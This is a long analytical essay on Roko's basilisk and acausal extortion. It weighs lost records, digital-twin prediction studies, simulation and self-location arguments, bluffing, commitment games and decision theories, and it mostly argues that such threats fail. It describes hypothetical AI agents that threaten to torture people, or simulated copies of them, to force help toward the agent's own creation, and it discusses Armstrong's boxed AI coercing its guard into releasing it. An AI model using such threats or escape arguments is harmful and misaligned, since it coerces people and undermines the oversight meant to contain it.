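These copies may be hard to read, because the information is in tiny shifts in the phase of the light waves, which a human eye could not detect. Objects wider than a hair also leave evidence of their position in ordinary reflected light, which people can easily see. The figure of 100 million is only a rough guide. Strasberg (2026), in *Redundant Records of the Past*, points out that the calculation assumes an object much smaller than the wavelength of the light, which for visible light means smaller than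 a virus. A grain one micrometer across is larger than the wavelength of visible light.

### Copies in space and copies on Earth

Most copies of information carried by light soon move out of reach. Bennett describes a raindrop that makes a small crater in drying mud. While the crater lasts, light reflecting off it carries away a great many copies of its position. When the next rain washes the crater away, the copying stops and the last copies fly off into space. He thinks that if nobody photographed the mud, the information is no longer on Earth, though it still exists elsewhere in the universe.

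Bennett goes further and argues that people on Earth then have little reason to think the drop really fell in one place rather than another. He admits this is a matter of taste. The distinction makes no difference to Alice, since Bob's t − f is 0 whether an escaped fact is hidden from him or is no longer definite.

A single physical record can be more useful than trillions of copies carried by light, because the light moves out of reach. Strasberg cites an estimate that people have recovered fossils of between one in 16,000 and one in 80 million *Tyrannosaurus rex* individuals. Those animals also reflected sunlight, but that light is now at least 66 million light-years away, so paleontologists study the bones.

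Matter can also keep a record of something after the thing itself has changed. In one of Strasberg's models, a light wave in a leaky cavity loses its energy to 1,000 surrounding oscillators. The oscillators end up with a reliable record of how the wave started but little information about its present state. Unlike molecules of air, which collide constantly, these oscillators don't disturb one another.

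People can also make durable records deliberately. Bennett suggests preserving evidence of crimes by burying many digital copies in stable rock until it is safe to publish them, which might discourage crime even under a despot. This resembles Bob's threat, except that the people who bury the evidence can warn the despot about it.

### Which facts are probably gone?

Nobody has measured how long the evidence of a single human decision lasts, so the answers for Alice are inferences from the physics.

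| Fact about Alice | What happened to the evidence | Could Bob recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact state of her brain when she chose | It mixed with her surroundings and left as heat | Almost certainly not |
| A thought she never mentioned or acted on | It lasted at most as long as her brain | Probably not |
| A small cash gift | A few papers and memories held it for a while | Perhaps, with luck |
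| A large donation that founded a school | It spread into accounts, letters, buildings and careers | Probably |

Bennett thinks evidence is still on Earth of where Venetians dropped gold rings into their lagoon, which they did every year for centuries to marry the city to the sea. He says the pattern of rice grains in today's lunch will be lost. He is unsure whether information survives about the contents of lost classical writings or the fate of Jimmy Hoffa, an American labor leader who disappeared in 1975. He suggests that to remove all the evidence of a murder, the killer would have to cremate the body, dissolve the ashes in the ocean, never tell anyone and arrange to have his own remains destroyed in the same way.

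The record of a public act can disappear too, as many of Sappho's poems did after people stopped copying them. But Bennett thinks people are unlikely to forget information once it has spread widely enough (*Entanglement, Decoherence, and the fate of Jimmy Hoffa*). A donation that founded a school could leave evidence in thousands of places.

The exact state of Alice's brain is at the other extreme. Her brain was warm, so its molecules moved constantly, and the energy it used soon became heat. A thought she kept to herself could last longer if it changed the connections between her brain cells, but Bob probably can't recover it unless someone preserved her brain. He may still guess it better than chance, for instance if people who wrote emails like hers usually thought the same way.

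## Could a simulation of the person replace the missing record?

Bob could do more than guess from Alice's emails if he had a model that used everything he knew about her to make a prediction. People who discuss acausal threats often assume that a later agent would simulate its target, which means running a model of her detailed enough to produce her choices. On that assumption, the agent would know what she had done even if no record survived.

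Bob could use simulation in several ways. He might try to rebuild Alice herself, with her memories and opinions, from the traces she left. He might use a much rougher model to predict only whether she donated. Or he might give up on learning about Alice, simulate many people who could have lived when she did, and punish those who refuse.

### Rebuilding Alice

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an especially optimistic proposal for rebuilding the dead in his book *Mind Children*. According to The New Atlantis, which quotes the passage, he would start with a person's genetic code, films of her, handwriting samples, medical records and the memories of people who knew her. Archaeologists already infer a good deal about historical figures from old documents, pottery and X-rays of mummies. Moravec thought superintelligent archaeologists with far better instruments could reconstruct long-dead people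 "in near-perfect detail at any stage of their life".

In *You Only Live Twice*, Turchin describes how an AI might simulate a particular person, because he hopes that AI will resurrect the dead. The AI could adjust a general model of the human mind until it behaved like the person. It could predict her next post from everything she had posted online, as a language model continues a text. Or it could simulate her whole life from her DNA and upbringing, and correct the simulation whenever it departed from known facts.

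Turchin thinks it would be more efficient to simulate all of humanity at once. A simulation of one life has to include hundreds or thousands of other people anyway, and a single piece of evidence can bear on many minds. For example, if a town had a tower, everybody who lived there knew about it.

A simulation could help Bob get more out of his evidence. A friend's letter might contain a hint about Alice's donation that he would notice only if he modeled them both. But he can correct the simulation only where he knows what happened. Turchin's AI would make sure that its Homer wrote the *Iliad*, because we have the *Iliad*. If Bob has a record of Alice's donation, he doesn't need the simulation to learn about it. If he has neither a record nor any indirect evidence, he can't correct a simulated Alice who makes the wrong choice.

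Turchin acknowledges this difficulty, which he calls the lost information problem. For example, he thinks we will never know whether Tsar Alexander I took part in the plot to kill his father. He expects good reconstructions of people who died in the 21st century, but expects uncertainty to grow exponentially for people who lived earlier.

Turchin's solution builds on the writer Paul Almond's proposal to fill an empty brain-scan file with random bits from a quantum device. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe, so every possible mind would appear in some branch. Turchin illustrates the drawbacks with a man who wants to bring back his friend John Smith but remembers him only as "John S." If the device picks characters at random, fewer than one in 10³⁰ of the resulting people will have the right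 name.

Turchin proposes four improvements:

- The AI starts from a general model of the human mind, which produces only plausible people. In the example, this raises the share of John Smiths to about one in 10¹⁰.
- It uses everything the man remembers, which leaves only John Smith and John Simpson. A quantum coin toss decides between them.
- The man counts on his counterparts in other universes, including some whose friend really was John Simpson, to toss the same coin. Each universe produces a Smith in half of its branches and a Simpson in the other half, so neither friend is lost overall.
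- The AI puts the randomness into a simulated life history instead of the finished mind, so that the person's memories fit together.

This might comfort someone who wants every John to live again somewhere, although Turchin notes that it fails if there is no multiverse or if too few of the counterparts cooperate. But it doesn't help Bob. Suppose that instead of choosing a surname, the coin decides whether the rebuilt Alice remembers donating. She then remembers refusing half the time, whether the original refused or helped. If Bob punishes her for that memory, t and f are both 0.5, so t − f is 0.

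Turchin recommends filling in some missing decisions at random. Suppose a person spent a night with toothache and then had to decide whether to pay for an implant, and no record shows what he decided. To spare him the pain, the AI could leave that night out of the simulation and pick his decision at random. If Bob filled in Alice's donation this way, whether he punished her would depend on a random choice, not on what she did.

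The New Atlantis objects to Moravec's scheme because the surviving evidence is mostly external. A movie ticket suggests that someone went to a film, but doesn't show why she went or what she thought of it. An email contains only what she wanted somebody else to read. Historians keep writing new biographies of Abraham Lincoln because the known facts support many interpretations. Even if Bob built every person who fits the evidence, including the real Alice, he would have no way to tell which one she was.

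Bob could still use the candidates to estimate the chance that she refused, but rebuilding only one would waste some of his evidence. Suppose that half of a group refused, and that 80% of the refusers and 20% of the others left one kind of diary, while everyone else left a second kind. If Bob punishes everyone who left the first kind, t is 0.8, f is 0.2 and t − f is 0.6. If he instead builds one random person who fits each diary, and punishes the diary's author if that person refused, t is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 and f is 0.32, so t − f falls to 0.36.

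### How well can models predict a particular person?

Bob doesn't need Alice's memories if he can predict her choice. Researchers have recently tested how well language models predict a particular person's answers, and they often call these models digital twins.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is an early and widely cited test of how well a language model can simulate specific people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and a language model then used each transcript to answer survey questions as that person would. The 2024 version reported that the model reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again two weeks later.

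A later revision of the study uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. It covers 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and five economic games played for real money.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly | Average error in the games (on a scale from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.39 |
| The group's most common answer, or its average choice in the games | 59.3% | 0.28 |
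| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

The original 85% is less impressive than it sounds, because it is relative to people's own consistency. On the revised figures, always guessing the most common answer would score 75% by this measure. But the model given both interviews and surveys closes about two thirds of the gap between that score and people's own consistency.

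Bob might not need a full interview either. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each transcript at random, the model still predicted 67.1% of the answers. They estimate that the interviews contained direct answers to about one question in ten, and that the model could infer answers to another four in ten from them.

The games are closer to Alice's situation, because players decided how much money to keep and how much to share, contribute or entrust to others. One game was a prisoner's dilemma. The interviews didn't help at all in predicting choices in the games, and no version of the model given only a description of the person clearly did better than guessing the group's average choice. Players chose fairly consistently when they repeated the games, so there was something to predict. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's tendency to choose the option that earned the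 most money more often than real people do.

### Do the models know the person or only the average?

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking and preferences. Simulations of these people, built from some of their answers, predicted the answers that the researchers had held back with about 72% accuracy. That is 88% of the rate at which people gave the same answers when asked again.

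*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) then tested the same twins on new questions. Its 19 studies compared 1,784 of the original participants with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article. Accuracy meant how close the twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that answered 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scored 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers, 0.734 for the same model with no information about the person, and 0.746 for a model given only demographic facts.

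Peng and colleagues also measured how well the twins distinguished one person from another on the same question. The average correlation was 0.197, about the same as between people's height and intelligence. Demographic facts alone gave a correlation of 0.145.

These results suggest that much of the accuracy comes from knowing what people in general say. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested this on four public datasets by measuring how well models predicted each person's differences from the average answer to each question, such as liking jazz more than most people do. The models' predictions explained 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in these differences. In all four datasets, the average of other people's answers predicted a person's answers more accurately than the model did.

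Some of the remaining variation is noise, since people don't always answer the same way twice. But in the dataset where participants answered the questions again, 61% of the variation was stable. Most of this stable variation came from how each person reacted to particular questions, and the model recovered only about a tenth of that part. The person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. One old record of how Alice responded to a similar request could therefore help Bob more than 500 answers about other things.

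Other recent studies are mostly discouraging. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that predictions of people's personality scores often stayed close to the population average, although GPT-4 did better on some traits. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that telling an ordinary chat model who it was supposed to be did not improve its predictions of individuals on a set of psychological tasks.

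These findings are partly consistent with the better results from interviews. Park and colleagues predicted people's opinions from surveys and interviews about their lives and other opinions, and this evidence often bears directly on the question. Ahn and colleagues likewise found that their model predicted people's support for policies much better than it predicted their answers to other questions. Bob's best hope would therefore be to find evidence closely related to Alice's decision, such as what she thought of charities and how she responded when friends asked her for money.

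### What a weak prediction is worth

Bob's threat can work even if his predictions of people's generosity correlate with the truth at only 0.2, which is poor by the standards of social science. Suppose predicted and actual generosity both follow a bell curve, and the less generous half of the population refuses. If Bob punishes everyone whose predicted generosity is below average, he punishes about 56% of refusers and 44% of helpers. This makes t − f about 0.13, which is just enough for the threat to work at q = 0.01 with the stakes used before.

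However, Alice may have no reason to count all of this difference. In one of the datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, demographic facts such as age, income and politics explained 2.2% of the variation in people's differences from the average, and their full survey record explained 4.4%. So about half of the model's predictive power came from facts that Alice already knows about herself and that donating won't change.

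How much of the rest she should count depends on her decision theory. Under CDT she should ignore it, as she would her old diary. Under EDT she should count it only as far as her choice gives her new evidence about the prediction. Under FDT she should count it only if Bob's model resembles her own reasoning. The twins that Peng and colleagues studied seem to fall far short of that resemblance, since their answers were closer to those of twins built from demographic facts alone than to those of the people they represented.

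### Why a donation is harder to predict than an opinion

People give up nothing by answering a survey, whereas in Roko's version of the threat, helping costs a person all of her disposable income. The economic games were played for real but small stakes, and even then rich descriptions of the players did not improve predictions. Peng and colleagues also found lower correlations on questions where people wanted to make a good impression, as they often do when asked about giving.

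Very few people give away everything they can spare, so a model that predicted refusal for everyone would almost always be right, but it would be useless to Bob. To do better, Bob would need to learn what the exceptions have in common. If one person in 10,000 gives this much, a dataset of 2,000 people would probably contain none of them.

Bob also won't have the kind of evidence these studies used. Participants answered carefully designed questions for hours, and researchers could check the predictions against new answers. Bob can't ask Alice anything, and he may have only a few messages and receipts.

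Still, records of what other people did could help Bob. Ahn and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on other participants' answers to the same question it had to predict. It explained 9.0% and 15.4% of people's differences from the average in two datasets, while language models without those answers explained 4.4% and 5.3%. If donation records survive for some of the people Alice knew, Bob could use them to learn which kinds of people donated and apply this to Alice. Records of her own behavior might also help. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites evidence that training a model on what people did can improve predictions of what they do later.

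Aaronson considered a more extreme case in reply to a reader who argued that someone could violate your privacy by predicting you. He imagined aliens who study your parents before your conception and correctly predict the course of your life. He thought they might well reveal something embarrassing, such as a genetic defect. But he doubted that they could predict anything about you in particular if they had studied only your ancestors of a thousand years ago, because of chaos, quantum randomness and gaps in their knowledge. They couldn't even say which future person was you. At best, they could run many simulations and forecast the range of possible futures for a population.

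Bob lives after Alice, so he may at least know that she existed. But if he only knows about her ancestors or her society, he is in much the same position as the aliens. He might correctly estimate that 3% of people like her donated, but still not know whether she did.

### Simulating people who might have lived

One LessWrong user put the chance that a later agent would resurrect and torture him at about one in ten billion, give or take a factor of 100, partly because it would require a record of enough of his brain state to rebuild him. Another user replied that the agent needn't reproduce anyone exactly. It could simulate a vast number of possible people, each just well enough that the person inside couldn't tell she was simulated. He added that he might himself be an imperfect copy of somebody else.

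The first user suspected a trick with the word "you". He said that an entity controls a simulated person and somehow believes this influences a different person in the distant past. He couldn't see why that should affect his decisions.

The reply avoids the problem of the missing record, but only for the simulated people. Suppose Bob knows nothing about Alice and simulates a million people in circumstances like hers. Each hears about the threat and decides whether to donate. Bob can see what each one chooses because he is running the simulation, so if he punishes only the refusers, his hit rate is 1 and his false-alarm rate is 0. These rates don't cover Alice, who is long dead and to whom nothing has happened.

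The threat can affect her only if she thinks she might be one of the simulated people. In Stuart Armstrong's 2010 LessWrong post *The AI in a box boxes you*, for example, an AI confined to a computer asks its guard to release it. If he refuses, it says, it will create several million conscious copies of him, put each of them in the situation he was in five minutes ago, and torture every copy that refuses. It then asks how sure he is that he is outside the computer.

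If the guard believes there are a million copies with exactly his experiences, he cannot tell whether he is the original. Many people would conclude that he is almost certainly a copy. This is an argument from self-location uncertainty, which means knowing what the world contains but not knowing which person in it you are. It would worry even a guard who follows CDT, because if he is a copy, refusing will cause his own torture.

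Armstrong's AI can tell the guard what it will do, and perhaps show him that it has the computing power to do it. Alice has to estimate for herself how likely such simulations are to exist.

### How likely is Alice to be a copy?

Let s be Alice's probability that she is one of the simulated people whom Bob will punish if they refuse. If donating feels equally costly to a simulated person, then refusing is worse than helping when sL is greater than c. With the same stakes as before, this requires s to be greater than 0.001.

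Suppose there is a probability q that Bob exists and simulates N people with Alice's experiences. There are two common ways to calculate s. Alice could first ask how likely it is that the simulations exist, and then how likely she is to be in one of them if they do. This gives

s = qN / (N + 1),

which can never be greater than q. Or she could give more weight to possibilities that contain more people with her experiences, in proportion to their number. This gives

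s = qN / (qN + 1).

If q is 0.0001 and N is a million, the first method gives an s of about 0.0001, and the threat fails. The second method gives an s of about 0.99, so Alice should be almost certain that she is a copy.

Philosophers disagree about which method is right. The second has the awkward consequence that Alice can become nearly certain of a far-fetched story just because it contains enough copies of her. As in Pascal's mugging, she could strengthen the threat by imagining more copies.

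*Is acausal extortion possible?*, a LessWrong question from a worried user, relies on large numbers in this way. The asker imagines an alien whose AI simulates us. He argues that if the many-worlds interpretation is right, this certainly happens in some branch of the universe, and a huge number of simulations could make up for the branch's tiny weight. For example, a million copies in a branch with a weight of 0.0001 would together count for 100 times as much as one original. But this depends on the many-worlds interpretation being true and on somebody in that branch running so many copies. Simulations in other branches would count too, including harmless ones.

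Harmless simulations would make s smaller. If 999 copies of Alice lead ordinary lives for every copy that Bob would punish, s can't be greater than 0.001. Turchin suggests that benevolent AIs could create many copies of people so that anyone who might be in a hostile simulation would probably be somewhere better. He calls the idea controversial and says it needs more work to avoid causing more suffering than it prevents.

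The quality of the simulations also matters. Bob's simulated people have to be like real people in general, but they don't have to match the real Alice, contrary to what the first LessWrong user assumed. Turchin describes the objection that most minds generated at random would have inconsistent memories, or skills they had never practiced. If Alice's memories fit together, this is evidence that she isn't one of those. If only one simulated person in 1,000 has a convincing past, a million simulations count as only 1,000 in her calculation. Bob can do better by simulating whole life histories, but this takes much more computing power.

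### Would harm to a copy give the original a reason to help?

Suppose Alice is certain that she is the original, perhaps because she thinks Bob will run his simulations only in the future. If she cares only about what happens to her in her own lifetime, the threat gives her no reason to donate, however many copies he punishes.

If she cares about the copies, she also has to ask whether their fate depends on what she does. Let w be how much she cares about harm to a copy compared with the same harm to herself. Let d be how much likelier a copy is to refuse if she refuses than if she helps. If Bob makes N copies, each with the same d, she has a reason to help when

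q × N × w × d × L > c.

If there is one copy, q = 0.01 and w = 0.5, then d has to be greater than 0.2. If d is 0, Alice's choice doesn't affect whether the copy suffers, so concern for it gives her no reason to donate.

An exact copy of Alice in an identical situation would have a d close to 1. But Bob can't make one without knowing a great deal about her, so the missing evidence still matters. A copy based on her age and occupation might match her choice only slightly more often than a stranger would.

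Even a stranger's choice might be related to Alice's if they think about the threat in the same way. A proponent of EDT could say that Alice's refusal is evidence of how people like her respond to such threats, including people Bob has yet to simulate. The relation may be weak, but with 1,000 copies, a d of 0.01 has the same effect as ten copies that always choose as she does. The relation counts under FDT only if she and the simulated people use the same procedure, and under CDT only if Bob bases the copies' behavior on records of what she did.

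Alice might also think a copy would be her. Turchin's hopes for resurrection depend on such a theory of identity, in which a person survives as a copy if she couldn't tell from the inside whether she was the copy or the original. Someone who accepts this theory might set w at 1 and fear a future copy's suffering as her own. But if Bob rebuilds Alice without evidence of whether she donated, he has to make up her memory of the choice, so donating now would not make the copy more likely to remember having donated.

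## Would knowing the choice be enough to make the threat work?

If every record survived and Bob could look up without error whether Alice helped, his hit rate would be 1 and his false-alarm rate 0, so the threat would work whenever qL was greater than c. The calculations so far have assumed a value for q, the probability that Bob exists and carries out his policy. How high q could be depends on whether Bob gains anything by punishing Alice, which he can't learn from records of her choices.

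### Bob's motive

If Bob follows CDT, he gains nothing by punishing Alice for a choice she has already made. Yudkowsky called this the "most blatant obstacle" to the basilisk in a 2014 comment quoted on LessWrong. Bob also has no reason to investigate Alice, because he would leave her alone whatever he found.

A CDT agent might still punish Alice to frighten people in its own time, who can see what happens to her. But that is an ordinary threat aimed at those people. The agent's designers might also have built it to want revenge on people who refused. If the designers hoped to influence Alice this way, they would do best to tell her, and then the threat would no longer be acausal.

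Yudkowsky did not rest his case on CDT, because most theories that recommend cooperating in a one-off prisoner's dilemma also reject this first objection. An FDT agent asks which policy would turn out best, given that Alice may have predicted it. Let h₁ be the probability that she helps if Bob really would punish her for refusing, and h₀ the probability that she helps if he wouldn't. With a perfect record, punishing refusers is the better policy for Bob only if

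(h₁ − h₀)B > (1 − h₁)P + I,

where B is the value of her help to him, P is the cost of punishing her and I is the cost of investigating her. The left side is the extra help he can expect because of his policy. The right side is what the policy costs him on average. For a CDT agent, h₁ − h₀ is 0.

Suppose B is 1,000, P is 10 and I is 1, and Alice has a 2% chance of helping if Bob is harmless. The policy is then worthwhile if it raises her chance of helping to about 3.1%. The increase is small, but it has to depend on what Bob would really do. If Alice would be just as afraid of a harmless Bob, her fear gives him no reason to punish anyone.

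For the benevolent agent in Roko's post, P would also include Alice's suffering. Yudkowsky later wrote that it had been obvious to him that no such agent would punish people for refusing.

### Why a bluff is better for Bob

Yudkowsky's main argument in 2014 was that a blackmailing agent would want people to believe its threat but would then prefer not to carry it out. He compared this to a prisoner's dilemma in which one player persuades the other to cooperate and then defects. For Bob, defecting means keeping the resources he would have spent on punishment.

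Suppose Alice is so frightened that she has a 50% chance of helping, whether or not Bob means to punish her. Bob then gets the same help whether he bluffs or punishes refusers, but in the example above he spends 6 more on average if he punishes them. He has a reason to follow through only if his target could detect a bluff.

To detect it, Alice would need to know in detail how Bob makes decisions. Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he understood, nobody on Earth knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they were trying to. He thought two artificial agents that knew each other very well might manage to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, since both would want to. But Alice has no reason to make the same effort, because it would only give Bob a motive to hurt her.

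He had been more alarmed in 2010. His reply to Roko warned people not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give the blackmailers a motive, though even then he doubted that anybody knew enough to do so. In 2014 he said there were other obstacles that he was deliberately not discussing, in case his argument had a flaw. Nobody else can assess these unpublished arguments, so they shouldn't count for much either way.

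People on the site often give newcomers a blunter version of the bluff argument. A person who imagines a superintelligent agent can't tell whether it would really punish her or whether she only imagines that it would. The agent would know this, so it could save its resources by not punishing her. On this view, she would need to have done something more like mathematics to become a target, and even months of vague worry would be nowhere near enough.

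A common reply is that Alice might need only a rough model of Bob. Most of a superintelligent mind doesn't affect whether it punishes her, and the argument for punishing her is short enough for a person to follow. If that argument determines both Bob's decision and Alice's prediction, Bob can't reject it without making her prediction wrong.

The reply is right that Alice's model need not be detailed. In the example, Bob's real policy has to change her chance of helping by only about one percentage point. But her model does have to depend on what Bob is really like. The same argument that gives Bob a reason to frighten people also gives him a reason to bluff. Unless Alice knows which reason he will act on, her prediction will be the same whether or not he would really punish, and h₁ − h₀ will be 0.

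### Commitments that others can't see clearly

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which one player commits to an action and another sees the commitment imperfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight errors in what the second player sees eliminate the advantage of moving first. If this were true in general, Bob would lose that advantage, because Alice can see his policy only poorly.

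Huck and Müller (1998) tested the claim with a simple game in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*. In the payoffs below, the leader's comes first, and the choices have descriptive names.

| | Follower yields | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader commits | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader holds back | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower can see the leader's choice perfectly, the leader should commit. The follower then yields, because yielding gets it 2.40 rather than 0.80, and the leader gets 4.80 instead of the 3.20 from holding back.

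Suppose the follower misreads the leader's choice 1% of the time. If she is certain that he will commit, she will dismiss any sign that he held back as an error and yield anyway. But then the leader can hold back and get 6.40, which is Bob's bluff again. If neither player chooses at random, the only stable outcome is that the leader holds back and the follower stands firm.

Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding random choices. With an error rate of 1%, this game has another equilibrium, in which the leader commits 99% of the time. The follower always yields when she sees a commitment, and yields about 49% of the time when she doesn't. As the error rate falls towards zero, the outcome approaches the one with perfect observation. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger obtained a related result for games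 with more players in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (1996). Barring special coincidences in the payoffs, a game with a small amount of noise has an outcome close to at least one of those that perfect observation would allow.

The experiment also contradicted Bagwell's result. With a 1% error rate, the number of leaders who committed rose from 13 of 20 in the first round to 19 of 20 in the fifth. With a 10% error rate, it rose from 7 to 14. The published version of *Perfect versus imperfect observability* covers four versions of the game and likewise finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

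So a commitment can still work when the signal is slightly noisy, but not when it is very noisy. In this game, committing lowers the leader's payoff by 1.60 and getting the follower to yield raises it by 3.20, so committing has to raise the chance that she yields by more than 50 percentage points. That is impossible if she sees the wrong choice 25% of the time or more. Alice has much less information than these students, who saw a signal that was right at least 90% of the time. She sees no signal from Bob and can only guess what he will be like.

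Even if Alice could get a clear view of Bob, it might not help him if getting it took effort. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the leader leaves both players with the payoffs they would get if nobody could observe him. Intuitively, a follower who is sure what the leader will do won't pay to check, and a leader who knows this has no reason to commit. For Alice, the effort of studying a future agent closely enough to predict it would be much more than a small cost.

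### What Alice would have done

Whether a real threat can benefit Bob also depends on what kind of person Alice is. The argument below is an untested inference from how the threat is supposed to work.

| Alice's disposition | If she expects no punishment | If she expects punishment | What Bob gains from a real threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | Helps | Helps | Nothing |
| Yielding | Refuses | Helps | Her help |
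| Unmovable | Refuses | Refuses | Nothing, and he pays to punish her |
| Defiant | Helps | Refuses | Nothing, and he loses her help |

Alice made her choice with one set of expectations, so a record of that choice can't show what she would have done with different ones. If Bob finds that she refused, she may have been unmovable or defiant, or she may have been a yielding person who didn't believe in the threat. Even with a perfect record of her actions, he couldn't tell which without good evidence of what she expected and how she responded to threats in general.

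Bob doesn't need this information if he loses little by punishing people. Suppose 2% of people are yielding and can tell that his threat is real, 90% are unmovable and the rest are generous. With the figures used above, he gains an average of 20 per person by threatening everybody and loses 10. He would then punish an unmovable Alice along with the others, although the threat could never have influenced her.

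If Bob knew everyone's disposition, he would do better to threaten only the people who would yield. If they could tell that the threat was real, they would all help, and Bob would have nobody to punish. Better information about Alice could therefore protect her, whereas the argument from lost records suggests that she is safer the less Bob knows.

### Refusing every threat

If threats are worthwhile only against people who yield, Alice has a reason to be someone who doesn't. LessWrong's account recommends credibly committing never to give in to blackmail, while still accepting trades that benefit both sides. Yudkowsky called this an "obvious equilibrium" in his 2010 reply. He also suggested that a friendly artificial intelligence could cancel out whatever a blackmailer gained from people who gave in, removing the motive for blackmail.

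FDT supports refusal in a case Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her target $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target pays $1,000 within a day, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She runs it only if she predicts that the target will pay. Agents that follow CDT or EDT pay, since $1,000 is less than $1,000,000, so she blackmails them. An FDT agent would refuse even after receiving the demand, so a blackmailer who predicts accurately never blackmails it.

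The blackmailer may sometimes be wrong. If there is a 0.09% chance that she mistakenly expects a refuser to pay, refusing costs $900 on average. Paying costs $1,000, so the FDT agent still refuses. If the chance of a mistake is more than 0.1%, it pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which it would pay, which is probably a slip for 0.11%.)

FDT therefore doesn't recommend refusing every threat. With Alice's stakes, an FDT agent refuses only if the chance that Bob would punish a committed refuser anyway is less than 0.1%. If the penalty were a thousand times worse, that chance would have to be less than one in a million. According to LessWrong's account, nobody has formally defined an equilibrium without blackmail or proved which of these theories would recommend giving in to it.

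EDT agents are vulnerable to a stranger kind of blackmail. Suppose a homeowner hears a rumor that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumor is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying can't affect whether she has termites, but it would be evidence that she doesn't, so an EDT agent pays. CDT and FDT agents both refuse.

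In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz thinks FDT's advice about blackmail is insane. He imagines someone with a secret that would ruin him if it became public, who can keep it hidden by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is very good at predicting people but not infallible, and nothing like this will ever happen again. Schwarz says the victim should obviously pay. The victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid that, even if people who refuse are rarely blackmailed.

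Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He also grants that selfish FDT agents might do better over a lifetime, since they would receive fewer threats. But among people who have received a threat, those who pay do better. A reader replied that if the blackmailer usually predicts correctly, refusers are seldom blackmailed, so their occasional losses matter less than the threats they avoid. Schwarz answered that theories should be compared by their results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them, and not by average success across a population.

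An agent doesn't have to follow FDT to refuse. Schwarz points out that a CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay, and blackmailers would have reason to avoid that agent too.

His objection is also weaker against Alice's refusal, because his victim faces a real blackmailer, whereas Alice has only an idea of someone who might exist one day. If she follows CDT and is confident that Bob will punish refusers, she should still help. But she has no letter to make her confident, and the bluff argument gives her a reason to doubt that he will punish them.

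Some worry that people can't commit themselves reliably, or that they learned about this policy too late to adopt it. FDT doesn't require an advance commitment, because an FDT agent acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to acting. People are less consistent, and understanding a decision theory doesn't make anyone follow it. But if Alice is frightened and still carries on with her life as before, she hasn't given in, and Bob has gained nothing from her.

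A policy of refusal doesn't have to be perfect either. LessWrong quotes Yudkowsky on a game in which someone demands $6 of a $10 pot when $5 would be fair. He would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the person making the demand gets less than $5 on average. The same approach works against Bob, but Alice can yield only rarely if punishing her takes few resources. With the figures used above, and assuming she would never help a harmless Bob, her chance of yielding to a real threat must stay below about 1.1%. However, this matters only if she can tell that the threat is real.

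### Agents that want opposite things

Another objection is that Alice doesn't know what a future agent would want from her. Two possible agents might each want to exist and hate the other, so helping one would lead the other to punish her. A third might punish anyone who gives in to threats. Even versions of the basilisk conflict, since Roko's agent wanted donations to reduce existential risks, while later versions want people to speed up the development of artificial intelligence, which could increase those risks.

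The usual reply is that these possibilities are not equally likely. An artificial agent would probably prefer to exist, so it would be more likely to reward help with its creation than to punish it. The basilisk's fame might also make its demand a focal point, an option that people or agents settle on without communicating because it stands out. Agents intelligent enough to make acausal threats might also be able to coordinate their demands.

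Conflicting demands don't have to balance exactly to protect Alice. Suppose there is a probability q₁ that she will face an agent that punishes refusers and a probability q₂ that she will face one that punishes helpers, with the same penalty and perfect records. Helping is then worthwhile only if

(q₁ − q₂)L > c.

With Alice's stakes, she does better to comply only if the two probabilities differ by more than 0.001. If they are 0.01 and 0.0095, she does better to refuse. With a larger penalty, a smaller difference is enough, so this objection is weak against someone who imagines unlimited suffering.

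The reply also leaves Alice unsure what to fund. Even if she knows that an agent would want to exist, she doesn't know which agent will exist or which of the projects competing for her money would help it. If the agents did coordinate, they might agree to leave people alone rather than agree on a demand.

### The case for taking the threat seriously

A few people have argued at length that the basilisk may work on humans. They consider any artificial agent whose goals depend on its existence, rather than Roko's benevolent agent. Many people already find the idea disturbing, and some might act on it, so such an agent could expect its policy to have some effect. It could also use fewer resources by punishing people in only a small share of the possible worlds where it exists.

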